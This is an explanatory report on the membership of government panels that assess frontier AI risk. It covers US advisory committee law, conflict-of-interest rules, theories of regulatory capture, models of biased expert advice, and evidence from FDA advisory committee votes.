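# Who sits on government panels that assess frontier AI risk, and how membership shapes their judgments

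## What kinds of bodies advise governments on AI risk, and who chooses their members?

At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, a White House task force on artificial intelligence (AI) asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members are mostly technology executives, to assess the risks of AI. In *White House's AI task force gets to work*, Gold (2026) reported that the council would look at cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and the control and accountability of AI models.

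Governments seek advice on AI risk because they do not build the technology. Private companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and they often have their newest models for months before anyone outside can examine them. An official who has to decide how dangerous a system is can ask the government's own technical staff, academics with no stake in the answer, or the company that made it. Staff may know too little, or may shape their advice to please their minister. Academics may never have seen the model. The company has seen it, but would lose money if it were judged dangerous.

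### Who sits, and who appoints

An advisory body gives a government technical advice but does not itself make the decision. An in-house body is a unit of government employees that does its own technical assessments. The clearest examples are the AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Britain founded one in 2023 and the United States soon followed; the American institute, in the Commerce Department, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An independent science panel consists of outside scientists, mostly academics, with no direct stake in the product they assess. A panel with industry members includes people who work for, own or invest in companies that the advice will affect.

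Few real bodies fit one type exactly, and they differ as much in who appoints as in who sits.

| Body | Who sits | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| JASON, a US group that works mainly on defence questions | Mostly academic scientists | The existing members |
| Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon | Scientists, former officials, people from defence contractors | The secretary of defense |
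| National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021 | Technology executives, academics, former officials | Members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Mostly technology executives | The president |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Government staff, many of them from AI companies and universities | The department that runs it |
| CAISSI | Employees of the Commerce Department | The department |
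| International panels, such as the one behind the *International AI Safety Report* | Mostly academic scientists | Governments, by nomination or through the United Nations |

JASON recruits its own members. For every other American body in the table, a politician or someone who answers to one chooses them. The science council is the clearest example, because the president appoints its members and nobody else has to confirm them. President Trump set it up by executive order, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), and named the first members on 25 March 2026 in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026).

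Government, industry and academic membership can overlap. An in-house institute whose best engineers recently came from AI companies, and may soon return to them, shares some of the strengths and weaknesses of a panel with industry members. An academic with a consulting contract is only partly independent.

### What a panel judges

In judging risk, such a body decides which harms to consider, how likely they are, how bad they would be, and how much proof is necessary before acting. If an AI model gives good answers to questions about growing viruses, one panel might leave out biological weapons because its mandate (the question its creator told it to answer) covers only economic effects. Another might include them and put the odds of an attack very low. Two panels could agree on the odds and the death toll but disagree about whether a laboratory trial with students is enough proof or the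 government should wait for evidence of a real attempt.

A finding about danger also differs from a recommendation about policy. "This model helps a novice to grow a virus" is a finding, which an experiment could show to be false. "The government should license such models" is a recommendation, which also depends on what licensing costs and who pays. An engineer at an AI company may be the best available source on the finding but a poor one on the recommendation. Deciding how much proof to require is part of judging the risk, but it also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do, and a false alarm would do a great deal of harm to a company that sells the model.

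### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

In the United States, the main rules on outside advice to the government come from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). As codified in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2024), the Act covers almost any board, council, panel, task force or similar group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. These groups may only advise, and the president or a federal officer makes the decision. Britain has no equivalent statute and relies on a code of practice for scientific committees.

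Before the group can meet, someone has to file a charter stating its objectives, expected lifetime, costs and the official it reports to. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the group has to do. Its founders must also include provisions to keep "the appointing authority" and "any special interest" from inappropriately influencing the advice. Congress wrote these last two duties for its own committees when they draft laws creating advisory bodies, then extended them to the president and agency heads "to the extent they are applicable".

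The committee's meetings are open to the public, with advance notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and anyone with an interest may file a statement. The public can also inspect minutes, drafts and working papers, except for what freedom-of-information law exempts from disclosure. A federal officer must be present at every meeting and can adjourn it at will. When a committee gives the president a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what action will follow, or why none will.

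The requirement that committees be "balanced" remains rather vague. The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, reissued its rules in December 2025. Under the online version, the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), an agency recruiting members "should consider" which points of view it needs and whom the advice could affect, and a technical committee "should include" people with relevant qualifications. This guidance would not stop an agency acting in bad faith. It also appears among the procedures for committees that agencies create at their own discretion, so a presidential council created by executive order probably has to meet only the Act's broader wording.

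The Act does not cover several kinds of group. It excludes committees made up entirely of federal employees, so an in-house AI institute does not have to hold open meetings or balance its members' views. Under separate rules, the National Academy of Sciences publishes the names and short biographies of its committee appointees and invites comment on them. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve are exempt, as is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence whenever its director determines that national security makes compliance impossible. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the task force that commissioned the AI report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). On a plain reading, though, that exemption covers only committees that Clayton's office establishes or controls, so it would not cover the science council, which belongs to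 the president.

Classified work, by contrast, does not exempt a committee from the Act. The president or the agency head may close all or part of a meeting for reasons the federal open-meetings law allows, such as protecting military or trade secrets, but must give those reasons in writing. The committee still needs a charter and a balanced membership, and it must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

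The exemption for contractor-run committees is broader. The rules do not cover a committee that a non-federal organisation creates and the executive branch does not actually manage or control. JASON works through such an arrangement, in which the government contracts with a non-profit corporation that convenes the scientists. The rules also exclude meetings at which officials collect individual opinions instead of a joint recommendation. An official can therefore hear from ten AI executives in turn at a roundtable without having to give public notice, provide minutes or include an opposing view. Subcommittees that report only to their parent committee are generally exempt too, although they may do much of the drafting. Whether the rules apply can be disputed even for a body that Congress created. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*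 (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that a commission which had met behind closed doors had to comply.

### Two kinds of outside member

FACA governs the committee as a group, but ethics law applies to each member, and how strictly it applies depends on the type of appointment. People from outside government usually join a federal committee as either special government employees or representatives. According to guidance from the Commerce Department (2017), agencies appoint special government employees to get expert advice and representatives to get information from interested groups.

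Special government employees owe the government their own best judgment. They file a confidential financial disclosure when they join and every year after that, and most federal ethics rules apply to them. Representatives are not subject to those rules, and they speak for groups that the Office of Government Ethics (2005) described as having "a financial or other stake" in the matter before the committee. In its guidance on *Advisory Committee Members*, the office wrote that it expects representatives to "represent a particular bias".

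This makes sense because people know that a trade-union official on a workplace committee represents one side, and a committee of open partisans can reach useful conclusions if every side is represented. But the agency decides whether a member counts as a representative or an expert. Under these rules, an AI company's chief executive who joins as an industry representative has nothing to disclose, while one who joins as an expert must list his or her holdings and may have to withdraw from discussions.

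Special government employees must by default recuse themselves, meaning withdraw, from matters in which they have a stake. This is because a federal employee commits a crime by taking a substantial part in a government matter that directly affects his or her own finances or those of an outside employer. There are two main exceptions. The first is a waiver, in which the official who appointed the member certifies in writing that the need for that person's services outweighs the conflict of interest, a financial or career stake that could bias the member's judgment. The second is a standing exemption for committee members whose conflict comes from their ordinary job. It applies when the matter affects an entire industry and has no special effect on the member's own employer, and it covers the member's salary but not shares.

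Applied to AI, these rules are a little perverse, because they are tightest on narrow technical questions, where an insider's knowledge is most useful, and loosest on broad reports that may set a government's outlook for years. An engineer from an AI company could help write a general assessment of frontier AI under the standing exemption, since its conclusions would affect all developers alike. The same engineer would need a waiver if they also held a large block of the company's stock, and would almost certainly have to withdraw from a test of the company's own model. Advice on very broad policy may fall outside the conflict law entirely, because that law covers matters that focus on particular parties or on a distinct class of them.

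How much a member's possible bias matters depends on who receives the advice. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) argues that the standard for a committee member should vary with the decision-maker's ability to "discount or offset possible bias". A department with strong technical staff can listen to an executive and correct for the source, but one without such staff can't know how much to correct. *Twisted Advice*, from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, takes a harder line, arguing that committees that report on the state of the science should consist of screened experts without financial conflicts.

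### What the balance rule can do

The clearest test of the balance rule concerned policing. In October 2019 President Trump ordered a study of law enforcement, and in January 2020 Attorney General William Barr appointed a commission of 18 current or former law enforcement officials to carry it out. The commission had no criminal defence lawyers, academics or members from civil rights groups, and it held its hearings without announcing them in the Federal Register. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, asked Barr to add members with other views and sued when he added none.

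Government lawyers barely defended the membership, arguing instead that an exemption for meetings among federal, state and local officials covered the commission and that courts have no workable standard for judging balance. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* on 1 October 2020. Judge John Bates pointed out that more than twenty outsiders had testified, so the meetings were not limited to officials, and wrote that the court was "hard pressed to think of a starker example" of an unbalanced committee. He halted the commission's work and barred the government from publishing or relying on its report.

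*Trump's Law Enforcement Group Halted Over Secret Meetings* (Karp, 2020) quoted a lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund who suspected that the report was already finished. In November, Judge Bates replaced his first order with a milder one. The government could either repair the commission or publish the report with a notice near the front stating that officials had broken the law in forming and running it. Barr published it in December with the notice. The government later admitted that the commission's founding documents also lacked any safeguard against inappropriate influence (Bates, 2021, *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr*). The fund won nearly all the declarations it sought, along with a delay of about two months, the printed notice and some documents, but the commission's membership did not change.

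An AI panel would be harder to challenge. Bates acknowledged that courts may defer to the government on what counts as a fair balance, and his case was extreme because all eighteen members had the same kind of background. A judge would have far more reason to hesitate before ruling against a panel of a dozen technology executives and two professors. Bates also quoted a senator who said in the 1972 debate that advisory commissions at the National Institutes of Health should "not be all scientists". By that standard, a panel made up only of independent scientists is unbalanced too.

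### The power to dismiss

Balance rules govern appointments to a committee but do not protect members whom the president wants to remove. The National Science Board, which Congress created in 1950, oversees the National Science Foundation, a leading funder of basic research. Its members serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up every two years, so a president does not ordinarily replace the whole board at once. On 24 April 2026, all 22 members received an email ending their appointments "effective immediately". The email gave no reason, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. Members said that a report about the United States losing scientific ground to China had been due for release.

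A White House spokesperson later said that *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, raised doubts about whether people without Senate confirmation could exercise the board's powers. Jefferson Powell, a constitutional scholar at Duke University, found this puzzling, arguing in The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) that if *Arthrex* is a problem for the board, dismissing the members does not fix it. Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House science committee, defended the dismissals more bluntly, saying that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the priorities of the executive and Congress. By 17 May the White House had not announced when it would appoint replacements.

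Only Congress can abolish the board, but the president removed all its members, even though their terms were staggered to prevent that. Members of the science council, which exists by executive order, have even less protection.

### Capture, political control and lack of expertise

The mass dismissal is an example of political control, meaning pressure on a body's findings from the government that appoints and pays it. In 2025 the Trump administration had also dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which had played a central part in American vaccine policy. Governments can also apply pressure less openly. Victor McCrary, who chaired the National Science Board, told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that the foundation's leaders had orders not to share their spending plans with the board, although approving the budget was one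 of its legal duties. Staff in an in-house body always have a boss, so what matters is how closely that boss is tied to political leaders. In November 2026 PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that CAISSI officials were reporting informally to a White House office.

A public body is captured when money, information or a shared outlook steers its judgment towards the interests of those it assesses, which can happen without bribery. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX airliner, and its own staff had an incomplete understanding of the plane's new flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

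A body that lacks expertise cannot judge the evidence in front of it, or does not know what evidence to ask for. Between 1992 and 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received six serious complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff, who was running the largest Ponzi scheme in history. Its staff investigated his business several times without finding the fraud. The investigators were inexperienced, and they never checked with an outside party whether Madoff's trades had taken place. The commission's inspector general concluded in 2009 that nobody had bribed or pressured them. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm, had discovered the fraud and had been telling the commission about it since 2000.

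## By what routes can membership change a risk judgment?

A judgment that favors an industry is weak evidence that the industry produced it. Nobody bribed the investigators who missed Madoff's fraud, for example, but their failure helped him as much as a bribe would have. Laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can have the same effect as industry influence, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. Telling these causes apart requires tracing how a member's position could change a panel's conclusions.

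### What counts as capture

People now associate the idea of regulatory capture mainly with an article by the economist George Stigler, though Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein had written about capture in the 1950s. Stigler's article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. An industry that can use the state's powers to tax, forbid and compel can keep rivals out.

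Stigler's example was trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. Texas and Louisiana let a truck that served two or more railway stations carry only half the load of a truck that served one.

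Stigler overstated his case, as an essay in ProMarket argued fifty years later. He also thought one should infer a law's purpose from its effects, which is a bad method because almost any policy leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, make this objection and propose a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture has to set out a view of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser also has to show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to explain much of the shift.

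Few accusations of capture would pass this test. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new railway commission, because with age it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is only a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter.

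Suppose a panel that includes several AI executives rates the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons as low. The executives' shareholdings alone would not show that they biased the rating. A critic would also need a separate estimate of the danger, a sign that the panel had moved away from it (such as an earlier draft), and evidence that the executives or their companies had pushed for the change. Without these, the rating could equally well be an honest judgment, since the danger may really be low. Because the panel only advises, showing an effect on policy would also require evidence that the government took its advice.

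Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture, but they think observers currently see capture far too often. They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than having none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. An advisory panel can be tested in the same way, by whether the government judges the risk better with the panel's report than without it, and a panel that leans towards industry can still pass.

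### How companies influence AI policy, according to people who work on it

Most of the evidence on AI comes from interviews. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 online interviews that Kevin Wei held in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with congressional staffers, one serving and one former, five were with academics or researchers, and ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of those in Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Wei showed them a table of ways companies influence policy and asked what was missing and which entries mattered most.

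Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Deference to the status of industry figures and influence through the media came up in 7 each, and donations or gifts in only 4. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They mainly feared weak regulation or none.

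These counts record what people mentioned after seeing a list, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of influence succeeds. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union had enforced any rules on general-purpose AI, and they cover lobbying in general. Wei and colleagues say little about advisory bodies. They list advisory boards among the possible safeguards against capture, but warn in a footnote, citing a European interviewee among others, that too many industry members on such councils could make capture easier.

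AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) also sorts the industry's methods into categories, and draws lessons from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies. Its subtitle refers to "industry interference and government complicity", so it treats as established what Wei and colleagues had warned readers not to assume.

### Who picks the question

A panel's mandate can exclude some harms from the start, but mandates are usually loose, so members also influence which harms are considered when they interpret them. An AI ethics researcher told Wei that attention to programs that generate text and images lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. The researcher added that companies asked about those uses reply that the problem has nothing to do with them. Executives on a panel could sincerely steer it away from such uses, since they will tend to raise the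 problems their own staff work on.

Academics also have a slant, toward questions they can study and publish on. Few universities can afford the computing power to study the largest models, and according to one of Wei's interviewees, academics who depend on a company's computers tend to do research that is useful to the company. A panel of professors might therefore know most about the risks that companies have helped them investigate.

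### Who holds the evidence

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who lack expertise tend to seek it from the dominant technology companies. Hiring experts is a slow alternative. Regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more, as von Knebel wrote in a brief for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

A company can mislead a panel without telling it anything false. Suppose it has run twenty safety tests, three of which went badly, and it presents five of the others. An outside scientist has no way of knowing about the remaining fifteen. Someone who has worked at the company might know to ask for them, which is probably the best argument for having such a person on the panel. But a member who still works there may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and then the other members cannot tell what he or she is leaving out.

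Too much information can also overwhelm a panel. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how this happens to American agencies. The law requires them to consider everything people submit but doesn't limit the amount, so interested parties do best by sending more than the agency can process. Eventually only well-informed insiders can follow the argument.

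Nine of Wei's interviews in early 2024 touched on control of information, and only one touched on information overload. Interviewees mentioned how little OpenAI had published about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. Overload may matter more for panels than for agencies, however, because panel members usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year.

### Money and careers

Owning shares in an AI company can affect a member's contribution to the report even if the member is honest. People check unwelcome findings harder than welcome ones, so a member with shares is more likely to reread an alarming study for flaws than a reassuring one. Researchers have measured how much financial stakes shift votes on other kinds of committee, and the size of the effect varies with the type of stake.

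Money also affects who gets onto a panel. An interviewee told Wei that companies can fund researchers who already sincerely hold views that suit them. The funding doesn't change these researchers' minds, but it gives them a chair, a laboratory and many conferences to attend, so officials are more likely to think of them when choosing panel members. Even critics of the industry often have such links. Another interviewee recalled asking a group of people at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a large share of them had.

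Shutting money out entirely would also mean losing some information. In the formal model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an interest group produces more information when it has a chance of swaying the official who will use it, so making officials immune to influence is not generally the best policy.

Members who own no shares in AI companies may still hope to work for one. One of Wei's interviewees compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible leaders in AI policy are free of industry ties and would stay out of industry after leaving government. In several interviews, people thought this was not yet a serious problem but would become one when regulation arrived. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had already left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum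 on AI.

Career pressure does not always favour industry. A scientist well known for warning about AI would find it awkward to sign a reassuring report. Staff in an in-house body may hope to work at an AI company in five years, but they also want a good appraisal from their present boss this year.

### Shared outlook

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), Kwak, a law professor, tries to explain why American financial regulators gave banks so much of what they asked for before the crash of 2007 to 2009, when there was little sign of corruption. He argues that officials more readily adopt the views of people they regard as their own kind, look up to, or know socially, which he calls cultural capture.

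The supporting evidence comes mainly from experiments. In one, experimenters gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the trainees at random.

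Laboratory games are very different from bank regulation, but Kwak also gives an anecdote about bank regulators. In 2010 a team setting up the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak's account fits AI only in part. In seven of Wei's interviews, people discussed status, describing politicians who wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO" and executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date. But no interviewee suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry as bank regulators had with banks. Regulators can also identify with the other side. People often apply to work at the Environmental Protection Agency because they want to protect the environment, and critics have accused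 it of being too close to environmental groups.

Cultural capture would usually fail Carpenter and Moss's test, since it may involve no deliberate act by the industry. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it decided the outcome. In a blog post about his chapter, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he said the hard part was separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology". The same difficulty applies to any panel of AI engineers who sincerely believe their products are safe, since they may believe it because all their friends do or because they understand the products.

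### The standard of proof

How much proof a member wants depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, c the harm from acting when it is not, and m the harm from failing to act when it is. Acting is worthwhile when the expected harm from not acting, pm, exceeds the expected harm from acting, (1 − p)c, which happens when p is greater than c/(c + m).

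Suppose a false alarm does society 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9. The government should then act when the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. An AI company might bear all the harm of a false alarm, in lost sales, but only a third of the harm of a miss, because most of the victims would be other people. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If the evidence suggests a 15 per cent probability of danger, the company's engineer and a public health official will reach opposite conclusions, though each will probably describe the disagreement as one about whether the evidence is "sufficient".

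Companies can also influence how officials measure the danger. Before the financial crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed the big investment banks to calculate their capital with their own models, a change that Kwak lists among the industry's successes. In AI, several of Wei's interviewees complained that companies choose measures that are poor proxies for the harm. One said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this with debating strategy against the military using the military's own statistics. Winning such a debate requires staff who can produce their own statistics.

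### Turning many views into one text

A panel has to combine its members' opinions. The simplest way is to average them, which is also easy to analyse.

Suppose that each of n members estimates a risk on a scale from 0 to 1. Their estimates can go wrong in two ways. All of them may lean in the same direction by an amount b, the shared bias. Each also makes an individual error of typical size s, and because members read the same papers and know the same people, these individual errors may resemble one another. Their correlation, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the n estimates then has an expected squared error of

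b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The second term is the sum of the variances of the n errors and the covariances of all the pairs, divided by n². As the panel grows, this term shrinks towards zero if r is zero, but it never falls below rs² if r is positive. The first term does not depend on n, so adding members who share a bias does not reduce it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each panel has ten members, with r = 0.2. Outsiders are unbiased but imprecise (b = 0, s = 0.20), while insiders are precise but underestimate the risk (b = −0.15, s = 0.08). The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

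| Panel of ten | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ten outsiders | 0.106 |
| Ten insiders | 0.156 |
| Five of each, with errors independent between the groups | 0.099 |
| Five of each, with errors correlated at 0.2 between the groups as well | 0.107 |

The outsiders do better than the insiders here, even though each insider's individual error is less than half the size. The insiders would do better if their bias were smaller than about 0.097, and with no bias at all their error would be only 0.042. Anyone who argues for or against industry members on grounds of expertise is implicitly guessing whether those members' bias is above or below a threshold like this.

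The mixed panel does slightly better than the others because the outsiders halve the bias and the insiders make the estimate less variable. Replacing five of the ten outsiders with insiders reduces error almost as much as doubling the all-outsider panel to twenty, which would bring its error down to 0.098. But the gain depends on the two groups making separate mistakes. If insiders' errors are as correlated with outsiders' errors as with one another's, the mixed panel does slightly worse than ten outsiders. This could easily happen if the outsiders get all their information from the insiders, or if everyone discusses the question before anyone writes down an estimate.

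Panels usually negotiate a text and seldom average their members' estimates. The rules of the negotiation can affect the result more than the balance of opinion does. If every member has to approve the sentence "the risk is at least 30 per cent", the most sceptical member sets the figure, whereas if the sentence reads "at most", the most worried member sets it. Speaking order also matters, because experts who mainly want to look right may ignore their own information and follow whoever spoke before them, as the economists Ottaviani and Sorensen showed in 1997.

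### Advice from someone with a stake

An official who knew that insiders' estimates were always 0.15 too low could add 0.15 and get the error of 0.042. The Administrative Conference made a similar point about decision-makers who can discount an adviser's bias. But an adviser who expects the correction can lower the estimate further to offset it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice from an expert whose preferences differ from the decision-maker's. In a simple version of the model, a risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government chooses how strongly to act. It wants the strength of its action to equal the risk, and its loss is the square of the gap. The adviser's loss has the same form, but he wants the action to be 0.1 lower than the government does. Only the adviser knows the risk, but both sides know everything else.

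If the government took the adviser's figure at face value, he would report a risk of 0.6 as 0.5. The government would learn to add 0.1, so he would then report 0.4, and so on. The government therefore can't believe any exact figure. It can believe a vaguer statement if the adviser has no reason to lie about it, and the most informative statement of this kind is whether the risk is above or below 0.7.

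If the government hears "below 0.7", its best response is to act at the midpoint, 0.35. If it hears "above 0.7", it acts at 0.85. An adviser who knows that the risk is exactly 0.7 would like an action of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both 0.35 and 0.85, so he has no preference between them. At any lower risk he prefers 0.35 and at any higher risk he prefers 0.85, so he does best by telling the truth. A finer division does not work, because with these preferences each band has to be 0.4 narrower than the band below it, and a third band would have a negative width.

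This advice reduces the government's typical error from 0.289 to 0.176. Letting the adviser decide would reduce the error further, to 0.1 every time, though few governments would want to justify that to voters. If the adviser's preferred action were 0.25 or more below the government's, his advice would carry no information.

When an adviser wants less action, a warning is also more informative than reassurance, because it narrows the risk to a band 0.3 wide, while reassurance leaves a band of 0.7. A panel therefore learns more when an AI company says its own model is dangerous than when the company says its model is fine.

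Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second adviser. Both advisers know the true risk, and they speak in turn and hear each other. When both lean the same way, the government gains nothing by consulting the more biased of the two. When they lean in opposite directions, it gains from consulting both, even if each would have revealed nothing alone, because together they reveal the exact risk over part of the range. But two extremists reveal nothing between them, and a second opinion is also useless when an extremist speaks last. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), showed that allowing a rebuttal can lead the advisers to reveal the risk fully.

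On this reasoning, a government that already has one AI executive on its panel gains nothing from a second and should look next for a well-informed opponent. But the model assumes that advisers know the risk exactly. Real advisers make individual errors, so a second executive could still help by averaging them out. The opponent must also know as much as the executive does, so a campaigner who has never had access to the AI models would not qualify.

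Both models leave out evidence, such as the test results and logs a panel can request, and assume that advisers can say anything without penalty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with others in which advisers can hide information but cannot lie about it. If a panel knows a test took place, it can treat silence about the result as bad news, which is a good reason to require companies to register their tests in advance.

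The advisers in both models also don't have to work to find out the truth. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, found that an adviser who has to work for information passes on everything he learns but chooses to learn less. Both models also fix a single question whose answer is one number, so they leave out the mandate and the drafting of the text.

The models also assume that the government knows which way each adviser leans, which is uncertain in AI. A company might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up in the hope of rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between self-interested firms and sincere campaigners "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both gained when the law restricted the sale of alcohol. R Street Institute treats such alliances as an extension of Stigler's theory.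 Only three of Wei's interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to competitors in recent decades. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose livelihoods AI threatens, would also try to sway a regulator.

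## How large is the effect where it has been measured?

The best measurements come from medicine. Committees of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve new drugs. They vote in public on one company's product after an official reads out the members' financial ties, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted on the same drug on the same day.

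### Votes on new drugs

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, 2006) reviewed transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 of these committees held from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about members' finances. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting member declared a conflict, most often consulting work or shares, but members recused themselves only about 1 per cent of the time.

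Seventy-six meetings included a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular product. Excluding the members who had conflicts of interest made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but it did not change the outcome of any vote.

Individual members with a tie to any drug company were 10 per cent more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. The excess came from members with ties to the drug's competitors, who were 20 per cent more likely to do so. Members with ties to the drug's own maker were an estimated 26 per cent less likely, but only 11 meetings supplied data, and the true figure could be anywhere from 61 per cent less to 39 per cent more. It is hard to see why a tie to a competitor would make someone favour the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie of either kind may go with a friendly attitude to the industry, which would be the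 shared outlook that Kwak described in bank regulators.

The FDA drew a different conclusion, that its advisers if anything vote against their own financial interests. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a larger study for the agency, added vaccines and medical devices and extended the data to early 2008. It also found no sign that members favour their own interests. Excluding members with conflicts would have changed 7 of 139 results. Four would have become ties, and two ties would have broken, one in each direction. Only one decision would have reversed, a 9 to 6 vote in May 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, outweighed its risks in children aged one to four.

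Both studies treat a few thousand dollars of shares and a seat on the company's own advisory board as the same thing. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated them, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favour that members without ties had. If members without ties have an even chance of voting yes, this corresponds to a 60 per cent chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds, which corresponds to an 83 per cent chance. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with none (1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

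The advisory-board figure is very imprecise, since its p-value of 0.005 implies a range from about 1.6 to 15. It also doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because a company choosing doctors for its advisory board will naturally pick ones who already like its drug. That distinction hardly matters to a government choosing a panel, because the member will lean towards the company either way.

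These figures also explain why results so rarely change. The committees that Ackerley and colleagues studied had about 12 members on average, and at the median meeting one or two of them, or about 13 per cent, had a conflict, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, puts the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about ten percentage points, according to a report of the talk in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. With one or two conflicted members, the drug therefore gains less than a fifth of a vote.

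The effect is larger when many members have ties. In 2005 a committee reviewed the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. If the consultants had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Neither of the first two studies included this meeting, because the FDA classed it as a general discussion rather than a product review.

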